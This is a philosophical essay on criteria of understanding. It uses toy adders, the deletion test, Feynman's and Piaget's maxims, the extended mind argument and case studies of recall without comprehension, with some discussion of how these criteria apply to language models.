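# When Does a System Understand? Reproduction by Internal Means and the Competing Criteria

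## What a criterion of understanding has to settle

To understand something is to grasp how it works or how its parts fit together, which takes more than knowing facts about it. Plato and Aristotle made a state of roughly this kind central to their theories of knowledge. Modern philosophers mostly studied knowledge of single facts instead, and many philosophers of science distrusted talk of understanding because they took it to be about a feeling. Philosophers returned to the topic at the end of the twentieth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021). A criterion of understanding is a condition that settles, or helps to settle, whether a person, an animal or a machine understands a given thing. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have proposed several criteria, which lead to different conclusions about the same cases.

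Two simple calculating systems show why. The table adder stores the sum of every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, 10,000 in all, and answers a question by looking up the entry. The rule adder stores only the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying. Given 47 + 38, it looks up 7 + 8, writes down the 5, carries the 1, looks up 4 + 3, adds the carried 1 and gets 85. Both systems answer every question in the range correctly, but most people would say that only the rule adder understands addition.

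The table adder has no way to combine its entries, so it cannot compute 100 + 1. This explains the verdict better than memorisation does, because the rule adder has memorised things too. The size of the table also matters less than it seems. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque imagines a person who cannot add and who follows a book of instructions. One book contains a 10 × 10 table of digit sums and a procedure for working through long numbers column by column. Levesque holds that anyone who memorises this book has learned to add. Another has the same procedure but takes the digits two at a time, with a 100 × 100 table. He counts that as addition too, in base 100. This table has the same 10,000 entries as the table adder's, so storing that many sums does not prevent a system from adding.

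Asking both systems for 100 + 1 can show the difference between them, but not if the rule adder's procedure stops after two columns, because then it fails too. It still looks closer to understanding, because one small change would let it handle numbers of any length, while the table adder would need a new entry for each new sum. Levesque makes this point about his own book, which covers only lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. He thinks we say that its reader can add as a courtesy, since we can see how easily the procedure extends. How easily a procedure extends depends on what is inside the system, and a score on a fixed set of questions does not measure it.

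### Understanding why, understanding a subject, understanding a language

Even the rule adder may understand less than the verdict in its favour suggests. Nothing in it represents that the carried 1 stands for ten ones. Given 1:45 + 0:30 in hours and minutes, it will produce 1:75, because its rule is to carry after nine. A person who knows why carrying works will see that minutes carry at sixty.

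Richard Skemp (1976), in *Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding*, found the same gap in classrooms. He called having a working rule instrumental understanding, or "rules without reasons", and knowing both what to do and why relational understanding. A student teacher he knew asked a class for the area of a field 20 centimetres by 15 yards. The pupils, who had been getting their area exercises right, answered 300 square centimetres, because area was "always in square centimetres". Another boy multiplied decimals by ignoring the points and then restoring the total number of decimal places. He did the same for division and got 0.08 for 4.8 ÷ 0.6, which is 8. Skemp acknowledged that such rules are quicker to learn and produce a page of right answers sooner, and that a pupil who says "I understand" after learning one is using the word as many teachers do.

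The word "understanding" covers several things, and a criterion that suits one may be wrong for another. Understanding why something is so concerns a single fact and its explanation, and it seems to take more than being able to name the cause. In an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides. She now knows the cause, but she would keep asking until she saw how the moon's pull makes the water rise. Understanding a subject, such as quantum mechanics or the American Civil War, involves many connected matters and how they depend on one another. Understanding how to do something is what philosophers call practical or pragmatic understanding, and the rule adder has at most this kind.

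Understanding a language is also different from being able to add. A person may understand the question "what is forty-seven plus thirty-eight?" and be unable to work it out. The adders, by contrast, turn input marks into the right output marks, but nothing in them connects the numeral 7 with seven sheep. Levesque accepts this for his memorised book, whose reader can add even if he has never heard of addition and does not realise that he is adding. The distinction matters most for systems that process text. David Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that we need separate answers and separate evidence for whether these systems understand human language and whether that gives them an understanding of the world the language describes.

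### What understanding is and what counts as evidence for it

A criterion of understanding can be constitutive, defining what understanding is, or evidential, identifying what gives us good reason to believe that understanding is present. A positive test, for example, is evidence of a viral infection, but the infection consists in the presence of the virus. One false positive doesn't make the test worthless, yet in debates about minds people quite often reject an evidential criterion because of a single counterexample.

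The standard case is the Turing test. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a machine tries to pass for a human being in typed conversation. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* argues that intelligence depends on the processing that produces behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. His best-known example is a machine that stores a sensible reply for every point that any conversation could reach. It would pass the test, but Block holds that it "has all of the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, intelligence cannot consist in passing the test. Passing could still be evidence of intelligence, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely an unintelligent thing is to pass. Block's machine does not weaken the evidence, because it will never be built. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's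 *The Turing Test* includes a calculation by Drew McDermott that a lookup table for fifty conversational exchanges would need about 10^22278 nodes, far more than the observable universe has room for.

A critic can still attack the test as evidence, but must argue instead that a simpler fake might pass. This argument has some merit. Block describes Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program of about two hundred lines that picked out key words and fooled people in short conversations. A longer test with more suspicious judges would provide better evidence. Block also objects to defining intelligence as passing the test. Under that definition, the test can never give a wrong result, and it is absurd even to ask whether a machine failed for some irrelevant reason.

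The adders show that the strength of the evidence depends on who is being examined. An eight-year-old who gets all 10,000 sums right has almost certainly learned a method, because children do not memorise 10,000 sums. The same score from a computer is only weak evidence of a method, since a computer can easily store 10,000 numbers.

There is a similar uncertainty in the literature on practical understanding. As Michael Stuart describes the dispute in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, John Bengson holds that understanding is an intellectual grasp of a method and that skilled action is a manifestation of it. Others, including Adrian Currie and Johannes Lenhard, hold that the understanding is the abilities themselves. The two camps could agree on every test of a surgeon or a guitarist and still disagree about whether the tests had detected understanding itself or a manifestation of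 it.

The feeling of having understood deserves little weight as evidence of understanding. The philosopher Henk de Regt argues that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when their explanations are badly wrong.

### Degrees

So far the table adder has stood for lacking understanding and the rule adder for having it, but a system can fall between them. An adder could store each pair of numbers only once and use the same sum for either order. It would need 5,050 sums where the table adder needs 10,000, and it would capture one regularity of addition but miss the rest. A system that could work out the digit sums by counting would rank above the rule adder, as would one that could explain why carrying works. Freeborn's account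 includes a scale of this sort. A system that only memorises its data is at the bottom, and understanding increases as the system's inner model captures the structure of its subject more compactly and predicts successfully over a wider range of conditions.

A single scale is probably not enough. In *Explicating objectual understanding*, a person's understanding of a subject by means of a theory varies along three dimensions: how well she can use the theory, how well it fits the facts, and how well justified she is in relying on it. Unless she is sufficiently committed to the theory, she does not understand the subject by means of it at all. A student who is fluent in an outdated theory of heat scores high on the first dimension and lower on the second, and it is not obvious whether she understands heat better than a classmate who has the right theory but can barely use it. On the same account,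 the context sets the threshold for saying outright that somebody understands. A child who can carry digits understands addition by the standards of a primary school, though perhaps not by those of a course on the foundations of arithmetic. Understanding at any level is also understanding of a particular subject. The rule adder's competence with sums, for example, gives it no understanding of subtraction.

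### Language models

Much of the recent argument about criteria concerns language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. It writes by choosing a piece, adding it to the text and repeating the step. The computation uses a very large set of numbers called weights, billions of them in big models. The weights start out random. During training, a computer feeds the model passages from an enormous collection of text, compares each prediction with what actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more probable. Developers usually then train the model on particular tasks, such as answering questions helpfully. When training ends, whatever the model has learned is in the weights. If the model can also use a search engine or a calculator, an answer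 can come from that tool instead.

Nobody writes a table of sums or a carrying rule into such a model. If it adds correctly, its weights may hold something like the table adder, something like the rule adder or a mixture of the two, and it is hard to tell which by inspecting them. The network's size doesn't settle the question either, because a network able to memorise all its training data may still learn something general. Freeborn recounts a 2017 experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues in which ordinary image-recognition networks learned randomly assigned labels perfectly, which is possible only by memorising. The same networks, when trained on true labels, did well on new images. *Do PhD-level LLMs Truly Grasp Elementary Addition?* (2025) reports that models of that time added ordinary numbers accurately but did worse on a symbolic version of the task as the numbers grew longer, as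 one would expect of a system that relies on familiar patterns.

### The candidate criteria and what turns on them

Under the criterion of internal reproduction, a system understands what it has learned if it can produce it again from its own resources. A stricter version also requires that it could regain the knowledge after losing it. Under the prediction criterion, a system understands a body of facts if it can predict new ones, and under the compression criterion, if it has found a description much shorter than the facts themselves. Those who favour causal explanation hold that a system understands a thing when it grasps what the thing depends on and what would have happened if circumstances had been different. Others hold that understanding depends on internal organisation, so two systems with the same behaviour can differ in understanding because they produce it in different ways. Still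 others hold that a system understands only if it is consciously aware of the meaning of what it is doing.

The choice of criterion can decide whether a whole class of systems counts as understanding. Freeborn requires an adequate inner model and reliable prediction, and concludes that today's neural networks often do understand parts of their subjects, though in a fragmented way. Stuart requires skills that the agent is responsible for having, and concludes that no current or near-future algorithm has pragmatic understanding. The two conclusions are compatible because they rest on different definitions of understanding, but a reader who saw only the conclusions would think they conflicted.

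Trust also depends on the choice of criterion. Someone who only adds prices below a hundred can rely on the table adder completely, but not for larger prices. Freeborn has a similar worry about neural networks in high-stakes decisions, since a system that is accurate only near its training data may fail badly in a new setting. Ordinary speakers seem to use "understands" with something like this in mind, and one proposal is that the word serves to pick out those whose competence is robust. Wilkenfeld and his co-authors found that people are more reluctant to attribute understanding than knowledge to someone they learn has very little explanatory information, and that this reluctance is associated with whom they would defer to as an expert.

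A criterion also has to settle whether people can gain understanding by being told something. If I tell you that the next train is at 4:15, you know it too. Myles Burnyeat denied that understanding passes from speaker to hearer in this way, and Alison Hills gives a reason: understanding is an ability, and nobody acquires an ability just by being told something. Stephen Grimm objects that a friend who explains her lateness with the one word "traffic" has made you understand why she is late. But her explanation works only because you already knew that traffic slows journeys. A pupil could copy out all the table adder's answers and still not learn how to add 100 and 1. He could learn to add from the rule adder's procedure, but he would still need someone else to tell him why the minutes carry at sixty.

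## Reproduction by internal means: recalling, rederiving and making

A pupil who memorises the table adder's answers can give any of them without looking it up. He meets the criterion of internal reproduction only in the sense of recall, which is giving back stored material unchanged. Rederivation is stricter, because the system has to work out an item it no longer stores from other things it still knows. In making, the system builds the thing itself, or a working model of it, instead of a statement about it.

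A person can succeed at recalling, rederiving or making and fail at the other two. Many people can recall that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066, but hardly any of them could work out the date if they forgot it. A mathematician who has forgotten the quadratic formula can rederive it in a couple of minutes by completing the square.

*Evaluating Understanding*, by Bieger and Thórisson, illustrates making with an OR gate, an electronic component with two inputs and one output, which is 1 whenever at least one input is 1. Memorising that definition is easier than building an OR gate out of one AND gate, whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and three NOT gates, which turn 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. The circuit has a NOT gate on each input, an AND gate that receives both results, and the last NOT gate on the AND gate's output. If both inputs are 0, the AND gate receives two 1s and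 gives 1, which the last gate turns into 0. With any other inputs, the AND gate receives at least one 0, so the final output is 1. A student could recite the definition and never find this circuit, while a hobbyist could find it by trying wirings until one worked and still not know why it works.

If understanding addition meant being able to make an adder, the rule adder would do no better than the table adder, because both produce sums but neither can build anything that adds.

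### The deletion test

The usual test for rederivation grew out of a complaint about computer programs. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised programs that represented a notion such as happiness with a line like IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). The English words make the line seem meaningful to a human reader, but nothing in the program gives them that meaning. McDermott advised programmers to replace suggestive names with meaningless computer-generated ones, such as G1073, and see whether they still admired the system.

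The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky took this further in a 2007 essay, *Truly Part of You*. If the programmer replaces every name, the line becomes G1071(G1072, G1073), which could as easily be about hamburgers as about happiness, and nobody could restore the words from the program. Yudkowsky then applied the idea to people. Suppose a physicist tells you that light is waves, and you believe it. You can now say what light is made of, but you would expect the same things to happen if the physicist had told you it was made of little curvy things. To apply the deletion test, you ask yourself, "Could I regenerate this knowledge if it were somehow deleted from my mind?" In this case you could only ask a physicist again. A physicist could work it out again from how light behaves. For example, when light passes through two narrow slits, it makes bright and dark bands on a screen, as overlapping waves would.

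Yudkowsky's reason for caring about this is practical. A shepherd drops a pebble into a bucket whenever a sheep leaves the fold and takes one out whenever a sheep returns. An apprentice who knows only the routine will not know what to do if he accidentally drops in an extra pebble. Someone who sees that the pebbles stand for the sheep still outside will take it out. She might also notice a plant that drops a seed whenever a bird passes, and think of using it to automate part of the count. On this argument, people who could regenerate an idea can repair and adapt it, unlike people who were merely told it.

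The deletion test suits only material whose parts depend on one another or on something else the learner could know. Someone who forgot that the next train leaves at 4:15 couldn't regenerate that fact, but this wouldn't be a defect in their understanding of trains. People can do little more than recall a timetable or a telephone number.

### How deep the deletion goes

Deletion depth is the amount of related knowledge that a deletion removes along with its target. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Pythagoras' theorem, which relates the longest side of a right-angled triangle, the hypotenuse, to the other two. If he forgot every proof but remembered the theorem, he thinks he could prove it again. If he forgot the theorem as well, he is less sure that he would notice there was anything to prove. But if somebody gave him a right-angled triangle with short sides of 3 and 4 and told him that the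 hypotenuse could be calculated, he thinks he could work it out.

There is more than one way to find the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4 without the Pythagorean theorem. One is to put four copies of the triangle in the corners of a square with sides of 7, so that each side consists of a 3 and a 4. The four hypotenuses then enclose a tilted square. The big square has an area of 49 and each triangle an area of 6, which leaves 25 for the tilted square, so its side is 5. The same construction with letters in place of 3 and 4 proves the theorem.

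Yudkowsky's deepest case is losing the idea of mathematical proof. Somebody must have invented it, but he does not claim that he would have. I think the middle case is more instructive because the solver gets some help. Telling the solver that the hypotenuse can be calculated reveals that there is something to find, which is part of what the deletion removed. Anyone who runs the test has to word the question carefully, since a good hint can restore much of what was deleted.

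Suppose we first try to delete the entry for 38 + 47 from each adder. The table adder still holds 47 + 38 = 85, 38 + 46 = 84 and 38 + 48 = 86, and a person with the damaged table could work out the missing answer from any of these entries. The table adder cannot, because it can only look up the entry for the question. It lacks a procedure for deriving the answer from the information it still has. The rule adder never had an entry for 38 + 47, so it still gets 85 from 8 + 7, 3 + 4 and the carrying rule.

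If 7 + 6 is deleted from both systems, the table adder loses one sum and the rule adder loses 199. The rule adder needs that entry for the 100 sums with 7 and 6 in the units column and the 100 with them in the tens column, and 77 + 66 belongs to both groups. A compact store makes each entry matter more, so compression and regeneration can conflict. Neither system can recover 7 + 6, but a rule adder that could also count would recover it by counting up six steps from 7 to 13.

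If this better adder also loses the ability to count, it can't recover 7 + 6 either. A system that knew the other digit sums and knew that numbers can be regrouped could still recover it, because 7 + 6 is 7 + 3 + 3, which is 10 + 3. A person who had lost even that knowledge could put seven pebbles next to six and match the pile against the sheep, as the shepherd does. This method relies on experience with objects, which none of the adders has.

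One deletion is deeper than another only if it removes everything the other removes and something more. Some deletions therefore cannot be ranked by depth. For example, deleting the digit sums but not counting is neither deeper nor shallower than deleting counting but not the digit sums.

### Connected beliefs and the four levels

Deleting the carrying rule is more revealing than deleting any sum. In *Gears in understanding*, Valentine, of the Center for Applied Rationality, describes a student adding 25 and 18 who carries the 1 because the teacher said to. If the student forgets what to do when a column adds up to more than nine, nothing will suggest carrying. If Valentine forgot, he would wonder what to do with the extra ten and come up with something equivalent to carrying. The rule adder is like the student. To recover the rule, a system needs to know that the left-hand column counts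 tens.

Valentine proposes three tests of how tightly the parts of a model constrain one another: whether you could rederive a part you had forgotten, how much you could infer if one of the model's predictions failed, and how incoherent it would be to imagine the model staying true with one part changed. His example is a row of gears in a box. Someone who sees only the first and last gears has to take another person's word for which way the last one turns, but someone who sees the whole row can work it out, because each gear turns its neighbour the opposite way. If she forgets the answer, she can work it out again. If a thousand people tell her otherwise, either they are all wrong or she is wrong about how the gears are arranged.

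Valentine treats this as a matter of degree, running from scattered facts to an axiomatic system. If you forgot whether your mother enjoys history, you could make a good guess, which a stranger could not, but it would still be a guess. Valentine also treats it as separate from accuracy. A student with a coherent but outdated theory of heat could regenerate all its claims after forgetting them. Passing the deletion test is therefore evidence that a person's beliefs are coherent, but whether they are true needs a separate check.

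One of Yudkowsky's readers put the deletion test at the top of a four-level scale. At level 0 a person has only the labels other people use, and no outcome would surprise her. At level 1 she has a model that predicts successfully but isn't connected to anything else she knows. At level 2 the model is deeply connected to the rest of her knowledge. At level 3 she would find the model again, for the right reasons, if she lost it.

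The standard illustration is the sound of a racing car, which is high-pitched as the car approaches and low-pitched as it drives away. The level 0 answer is that this is the Doppler effect, and the level 1 answer is the formula. At level 2 a person can say that the car follows its own sound waves, so they bunch up in front of it, and closer waves mean a higher pitch. Someone at level 3 may not remember the formula but can derive it. Suppose the engine emits f crests of sound a second, sound travels at speed v, and the car approaches at speed u. Between one crest and the next the car moves u/f, so the crests in front of it are (v − u)/f apart instead of v/f. They reach the listener at speed v, so she hears v divided by that spacing, or f × v/(v − u) crests a second. With sound at 340 metres a second and the car at 34, the pitch is about 11 per cent higher than the engine's own. When the car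 drives away, the minus sign becomes a plus and the pitch is about 9 per cent lower than the engine's own.

Some readers doubted that the levels form a ladder. One had the level 2 picture but not the formula, which he thought he could probably derive given time. That seemed to put him somewhere between levels 2 and 3. The scale's inventor agreed that people can be partway up a level, and said the difference between levels 2 and 3 is whether a person was told about the connections or could have discovered them without hints.

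That line is hard to apply to oneself. A person who imagines having forgotten the Doppler formula still knows that there is one, roughly what it looks like and when to stop deriving, so she may well feel sure she would have found it. Imagined deletions are therefore weak evidence. Real ones are hard to arrange in people, although researchers can try to remove a chosen item from a language model.

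### Understanding as being able to make

The idea that we understand what we can make is much older than computing. In 1710 the Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico wrote *verum esse ipsum factum*, "the true is precisely what is made". On his view, God has full knowledge of nature because God made it, while human beings have that kind of knowledge only of what they make, such as geometry. He later extended the claim to human history and institutions. His principle concerns who originally made a thing rather than who could make it again.

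The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget came closer to that question. The cover of his *Où va l'éducation* (1972), a short book on the future of schooling, carries the words *comprendre c'est inventer*, which became the title of the English version, *To Understand Is to Invent* (1973). The English volume combines two texts he wrote for UNESCO, in 1971 and 1948. A fuller sentence attributed to him, for instance on the quotation site Past Wisdom, is "to understand is to discover, or reconstruct by rediscovery". For Piaget, then, inventing includes rediscovering for oneself what others already know. In the terms used here, he was asking for rederivation rather than repetition.

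The most quoted version is the physicist Richard Feynman's "What I cannot create, I do not understand," which appears in a Caltech Archives photograph, *Richard Feynman's blackboard at time of his death* (1988). Lower on the board is a less quoted maxim, which McGill Library's *Know how to solve every problem that has been solved* takes as its title. It is a plainer demand for rederivation, since the physicist must be able to find answers that other people have already found.

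Feynman's sentence makes the ability to create a thing necessary for understanding it. It does not imply that he understands whatever he can create, and people make many things they do not understand. Writers who cite the blackboard to support making as a test of understanding often need that further claim.

### Four tests together

The most systematic use of making as a test comes from the computer scientist Kristinn Thórisson and his co-workers. *About Understanding* (2016), by Thórisson, Kremelberg and colleagues, loosely quotes Feynman's blackboard as "If I can't create it, I don't understand it". It places understanding in an agent's models, the information structures with which the agent represents a phenomenon. A phenomenon has elements, relations among its own parts, and relations to other things. An agent understands it better the more of its relevant elements the models cover and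 the more accurately they represent them. An agent can model the relations within a phenomenon correctly without modeling its relations to other things. The rule adder comes close to this, since it handles digits and carries correctly but has nothing that connects a sum with sheep or minutes.

They propose testing four abilities, each on a scale from 0 to 1, because the models are hard to inspect. The agent should be able to predict the phenomenon, achieve goals with respect to it, explain it, and create or re-create it. Bieger and Thórisson illustrate this with an electronic adder that has delays built into its wiring. It takes three inputs of 0 or 1 and outputs their total as a two-digit binary number.

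Prediction is the crudest evidence of understanding, because an agent can often predict events just by knowing which ones go together. In the circuit, prediction includes reasoning backwards. For example, an agent that learns an AND gate's output is 1 can infer that both inputs must be 1. Achieving a goal requires knowing what causes what. In one task, every signal starts at 0, and the agent must bring a particular output to 1 within ten units of time while another signal stays at 0. The agent controls only two of the three inputs, and the delays force it to plan backwards from the deadline. Explanation ranks higher still, because an agent can sometimes reach a goal through a trick without knowing why the trick works. If one input of an AND gate has been on all along and the other has just come on, a good explanation of why the output changed is that the second input came on.

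Thórisson and colleagues call re-creation "perhaps the strongest kind of evidence for understanding". By this they mean producing a model detailed enough to replicate the phenomenon's necessary and sufficient features. They do not require a physical copy, since then no one could understand the solar system. This reading weakens the test somewhat, because a complete model of that kind is hard to distinguish from a complete explanation. Bieger and Thórisson suggest two ways to test re-creation. One is to press the agent for shorter and shorter explanations, much as science progressed from earth, wind, water and fire to E = mc². The other is a design task, such as building an OR gate from other parts. This keeps making and explaining apart, because whether the circuit works does not depend on how well its builder talks about it.

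They hold that a proper assessment needs all four abilities, each to some minimum extent, though they give no figure. In the terms of the previous section, these are evidential criteria. Thórisson and colleagues say outright that understanding is not the same as any of the abilities. The case for combining them is that something without understanding might pass one or two of the tests but would be unlikely to pass all four. In *Do Machines Understand?*, Thórisson and Kremelberg give the example of an agent that passes one test without understanding, by following a list of instructions to complete a task. They add that an agent may also fail at a task for reasons unrelated to its understanding.

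How much the combination adds depends on whether one trick could pass all the tests. For a robot that learns by watching its surroundings, it is hard to imagine a single trick that covers prediction, planning, explanation and design. But a system that has read millions of documents might recall all four, because those documents contain predictions, plans, explanations and designs on most subjects. Passing all four tests would then add much less to the evidence from passing one. Bieger and Thórisson's remedy is to test with new situations and new materials, but this helps only to the extent that the situations really are new.

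### What counts as internal

These tests do not specify what the system may use while taking them. The criterion of internal reproduction rules out being told the answer again or looking it up, for example in a textbook or with a search engine. A person's own notes are harder to classify, and a well-known argument in the philosophy of mind suggests that they may be as internal as memory.

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) describes two people who hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art and go to see it. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries and in which he writes everything he learns. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he consulted his notebook, just as Inga believed it before she consulted her memory, because the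 notebook does for him what memory does for her.

Clark and Chalmers consider the objection that real thinking must be portable, a package that a person can bring to any task in any surroundings. They grant that the brain's basic package is of interest in its own right, but reply that reliable access is what matters. Otto's notebook is nearly always there, and Inga too loses access to her memory when she is asleep or drunk. Not every resource counts. Otto's notebook does because he rarely acts without consulting it, can easily get at its contents, trusts them automatically and endorsed them when he wrote them down, although Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the last condition is essential. They thought the internet would probably fail several of these conditions unless its user was unusually dependent on computers and unusually trusting, a description that fits more people now than it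 did in 1998.

Otto passes the recall version of the criterion with his notebook in hand if Clark and Chalmers are right that the notebook is part of his mind, and fails it otherwise. The deletion test depends much less on this dispute, because a proper deletion has to erase the address from the notebook whether the notebook is part of Otto or merely something he owns. Although Otto and Inga store the address in different places, neither can rederive it once it is gone, and each would have to ask somebody.

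Tools that work out answers raise a problem too, as notes do. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates two parts of Clark and Chalmers' argument, one about beliefs and one about processing, and illustrates the second with a woman who always keeps a calculator clipped to her and uses it constantly. If the calculator is part of her mind, she can rederive 38 + 47 after any amount of forgetting, even if she forgets how to add. Most people would say that she and the calculator together can add, but would hesitate to say that she understands addition.

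Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik (2024), in *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence*, offer a way to describe such cases without first deciding where a mind ends. They characterise a subject's understanding of something by all the outputs it gives to relevant inputs, as some judge sees them. They call anything that improves those outputs a catalyst, which is inner if it is part of the subject and external if it is not. The analyst chooses where to draw that line. For example, Alice may understand physics with a mnemonic in her head and David with one in a notebook, and the analyst can assess Alice with or without her memory and David with or without his notebook. They consider understanding the multiplication table from memory, by an algorithm and from notes to be importantly different.

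Zhang and colleagues say that this provides a framework rather than a criterion, and the notion of a catalyst is broad enough to include a tidy desk or gravity. Still, the framework makes clear that we can't answer "can this system reproduce what it learned?" until we specify the system. For a language model, the weights are inner catalysts however one sensibly divides inside from outside. A passage that a search tool places in the model's prompt comes from outside, as does a worked example that the user puts there, and a model that repeats that example has not reproduced it from its own resources.

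It is harder to say whether text that a model writes on the way to an answer counts as internal. The text is in the context window with the user's text, but the model generated it using its weights. The closest human comparison is long multiplication on paper, which Clark and Chalmers use as an example of thinking that relies on the environment. Blank paper doesn't supply the product, so it would be odd to forbid its use.

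I think a fair general rule is to bar a resource if it contains any of the deleted knowledge and to allow it otherwise. A calculator is barred if the deletion covers 7 + 6. Someone rederiving the Doppler formula can use one, because it does arithmetic but doesn't contain the fact that the wave crests bunch up. The rule also applies to the question, since a prompt stating that the hypotenuse can be calculated contains some of the deleted knowledge.

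It is less clear whether the rule allows new observations. The phrase "internal means" suggests that a person must recover the lost knowledge by thought alone. On that reading, nobody could regenerate the claim that light is waves, because physicists needed experiments to reach it. But Yudkowsky contrasts asking a physicist with generating the knowledge as physicists originally did, which allows experiments and rules out only testimony. The two readings hardly differ for mathematical subjects but differ a great deal for empirical ones, so whoever designs a test has to specify which reading it uses.

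### The criterion stated exactly

To apply the criterion, we must specify a system S, some material M, a deletion depth D and a set of permitted means P. S reproduces M by internal means, relative to D and P, if S can still produce M after we delete D from both S and P, using only what remains.

The system may be Otto with or without his notebook, or a language model with or without its tools. The material M may be a single sum or the whole of addition, and producing it may mean stating it or building something that works. If D, the knowledge removed from the system, is empty, the system only has to recall M. If D includes M, the system has to rederive it, and the requirement becomes stricter as D includes more related knowledge. The permitted means include the time allowed, the wording of the question, any paper or tools, and new observations if the test allows them. The statement can serve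 as a criterion for what understanding is or for what counts as evidence of it.

Once these four things are specified, the criterion gives definite answers. For example, if M is 38 + 47, D contains only that sum, and no outside means are allowed, the rule adder passes and the table adder fails. If D also includes 8 + 7, the rule adder fails too unless it can count.

The choice of D matters even in this simple case. Suppose D removes only 7 + 6, and M is 17 + 26. The table adder still stores the answer, 43, but the rule adder cannot produce it because it needs 7 + 6 for the units column. The system that most people would say understands addition less well therefore does better on this question. The result reverses if D must include M itself, because the table adder cannot recover a sum it has lost, while the rule adder can rederive 17 + 26 as long as its digit sums and carrying rule are intact.

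## People and animals who reproduce without understanding, or understand without reproducing

The table adder and the rule adder are easy to judge because they differ in only one respect. People and animals differ in many respects at once, but illness, unusual talent and some careful experiments have produced cases of reproduction without understanding and of understanding without reproduction. The first kind would show that internal reproduction is not sufficient for understanding, and the second that it is not necessary.

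### Recall without comprehension

In July 2015 Nigel Richards, a New Zealander who did not speak French, won the French-language world championship in Scrabble. He beat 74 other players, according to DW's *The French-language Scrabble champion doesn't speak French* (2015). He had started memorising the French Scrabble dictionary only in late May. WGBH's *Winner of French Scrabble Title Does Not Speak French* (2015) gives his friend Liz Fagerlund's opinion that he "won't know what they mean", referring to the words. He later won the Spanish championship without speaking Spanish, after studying the word list for a year. ABC News' *A New Zealander studied for a year to win the Spanish world* reports that he lost one game out of 24, while the runner-up, who does speak Spanish, won 18. Fagerlund says that a block of words goes into his brain as a picture, which he can easily recall.

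Richards understands Scrabble. Whether he is a counterexample to the criterion depends on M, the material he reproduces. He produces only permitted strings of letters, so a defender of the criterion can say that he neither reproduces French nor understands it. That is fair, but the criterion then implies that he understands the word list, which contains very little to understand.

A patient who reproduced connected speech makes a better counterexample. *Isolation of the speech area* (Geschwind, Quadfasel and Segarra, 1968) describes a woman who survived carbon monoxide poisoning. The gas destroyed much of the cortex on both sides of her brain but largely spared the classical speech areas and the fibres that join them. In the nine years that doctors followed her, she never used speech to communicate and gave almost no sign of understanding what people said. Yet she repeated their sentences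 clearly, and if someone said "Roses are red", she would finish the rhyme. She also learned songs that came out after she fell ill. After hearing a record a few times she could sing along, and when the examiners stopped it she carried on to the end.

Her repetition of sentences is weak evidence against the criterion, because the examiner had just supplied the words. The songs are much stronger evidence, because she learned them, remembered them and sang them without a model to copy, which is all the recall version requires. The words were in a language she had once understood, but as far as anyone could tell, they no longer meant anything to her. Recalling a text is therefore not sufficient for understanding it.

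A person can copy without understanding even when their understanding is otherwise intact. The New York Review of Books describes a man, also one of Geschwind's cases, who spoke and comprehended normally and ran a successful business, but could not read what he had written. He could copy a text without knowing what it meant, but he could read when he traced the outlines of the letters with his fingers. He had the knowledge needed to read, but seeing the words did not give him access to it.

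### Copying steps that do nothing

Actions raise the same problem as words, since a learner can carry out a procedure correctly without knowing what its steps are for. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, tested this with a puzzle box that had a reward inside. A person showed each subject how to get the reward with a metal rod. She removed a bolt on top of the box and pushed the rod into the hole beneath, then opened a door at the front and used the rod to pull the reward out of a tube. The steps at the top were useless, because a barrier inside stopped the rod from reaching the tube. The box came in an opaque version and a transparent one, in which an observer could see the rod hit the barrier.

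Horner and Whiten tested twelve young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. Each watched three demonstrations before its first attempt and had three attempts with each box. They measured the percentage of rod insertions that went into the useless top hole. For the six chimpanzees that began with the opaque box, the median was 59 per cent, and it fell to 6 per cent when they moved on to the transparent box. The other six began with the transparent box and had a median of zero. When they moved on to the opaque box, where they could no longer see what the rod was doing, they mostly went on ignoring the top hole, with a median of 8 per cent.

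Sixteen children aged three and four did the same task for a sticker. They put the rod in the useless hole most of the time with either box. Those who began with the opaque box did so at a median rate of 71 per cent, which rose to 80 per cent when they moved to the transparent one. The experimenter had told them to do whatever they thought necessary and had left the room, so they were not simply performing for her.

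The experiment does not show that the chimpanzees understood the box and the children did not. Horner and Whiten point to earlier experiments in which children of this age could tell which parts of a procedure mattered. They suggest that the children paid more attention to what the demonstrator did than to the result, and perhaps took her actions to be deliberate and therefore worth copying. Children in a pilot study had told the experimenter they thought the game was about copying. A complete copy is therefore poor evidence for or against understanding, since the chimpanzees produced one when they could not see what the steps did, and the children produced one even when they could.

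Leaving out the right steps is better evidence of understanding. To do this, the chimpanzees needed some grasp of what the rod had to do, even if only that it had to touch the food. In separate tests, they usually chose a tool that could reach the food over one that could not. However, each group had only six animals. Chimpanzees also poke sticks into holes naturally, so the demonstrations may have taught them more about where to poke than how.

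### Requiring rederivation

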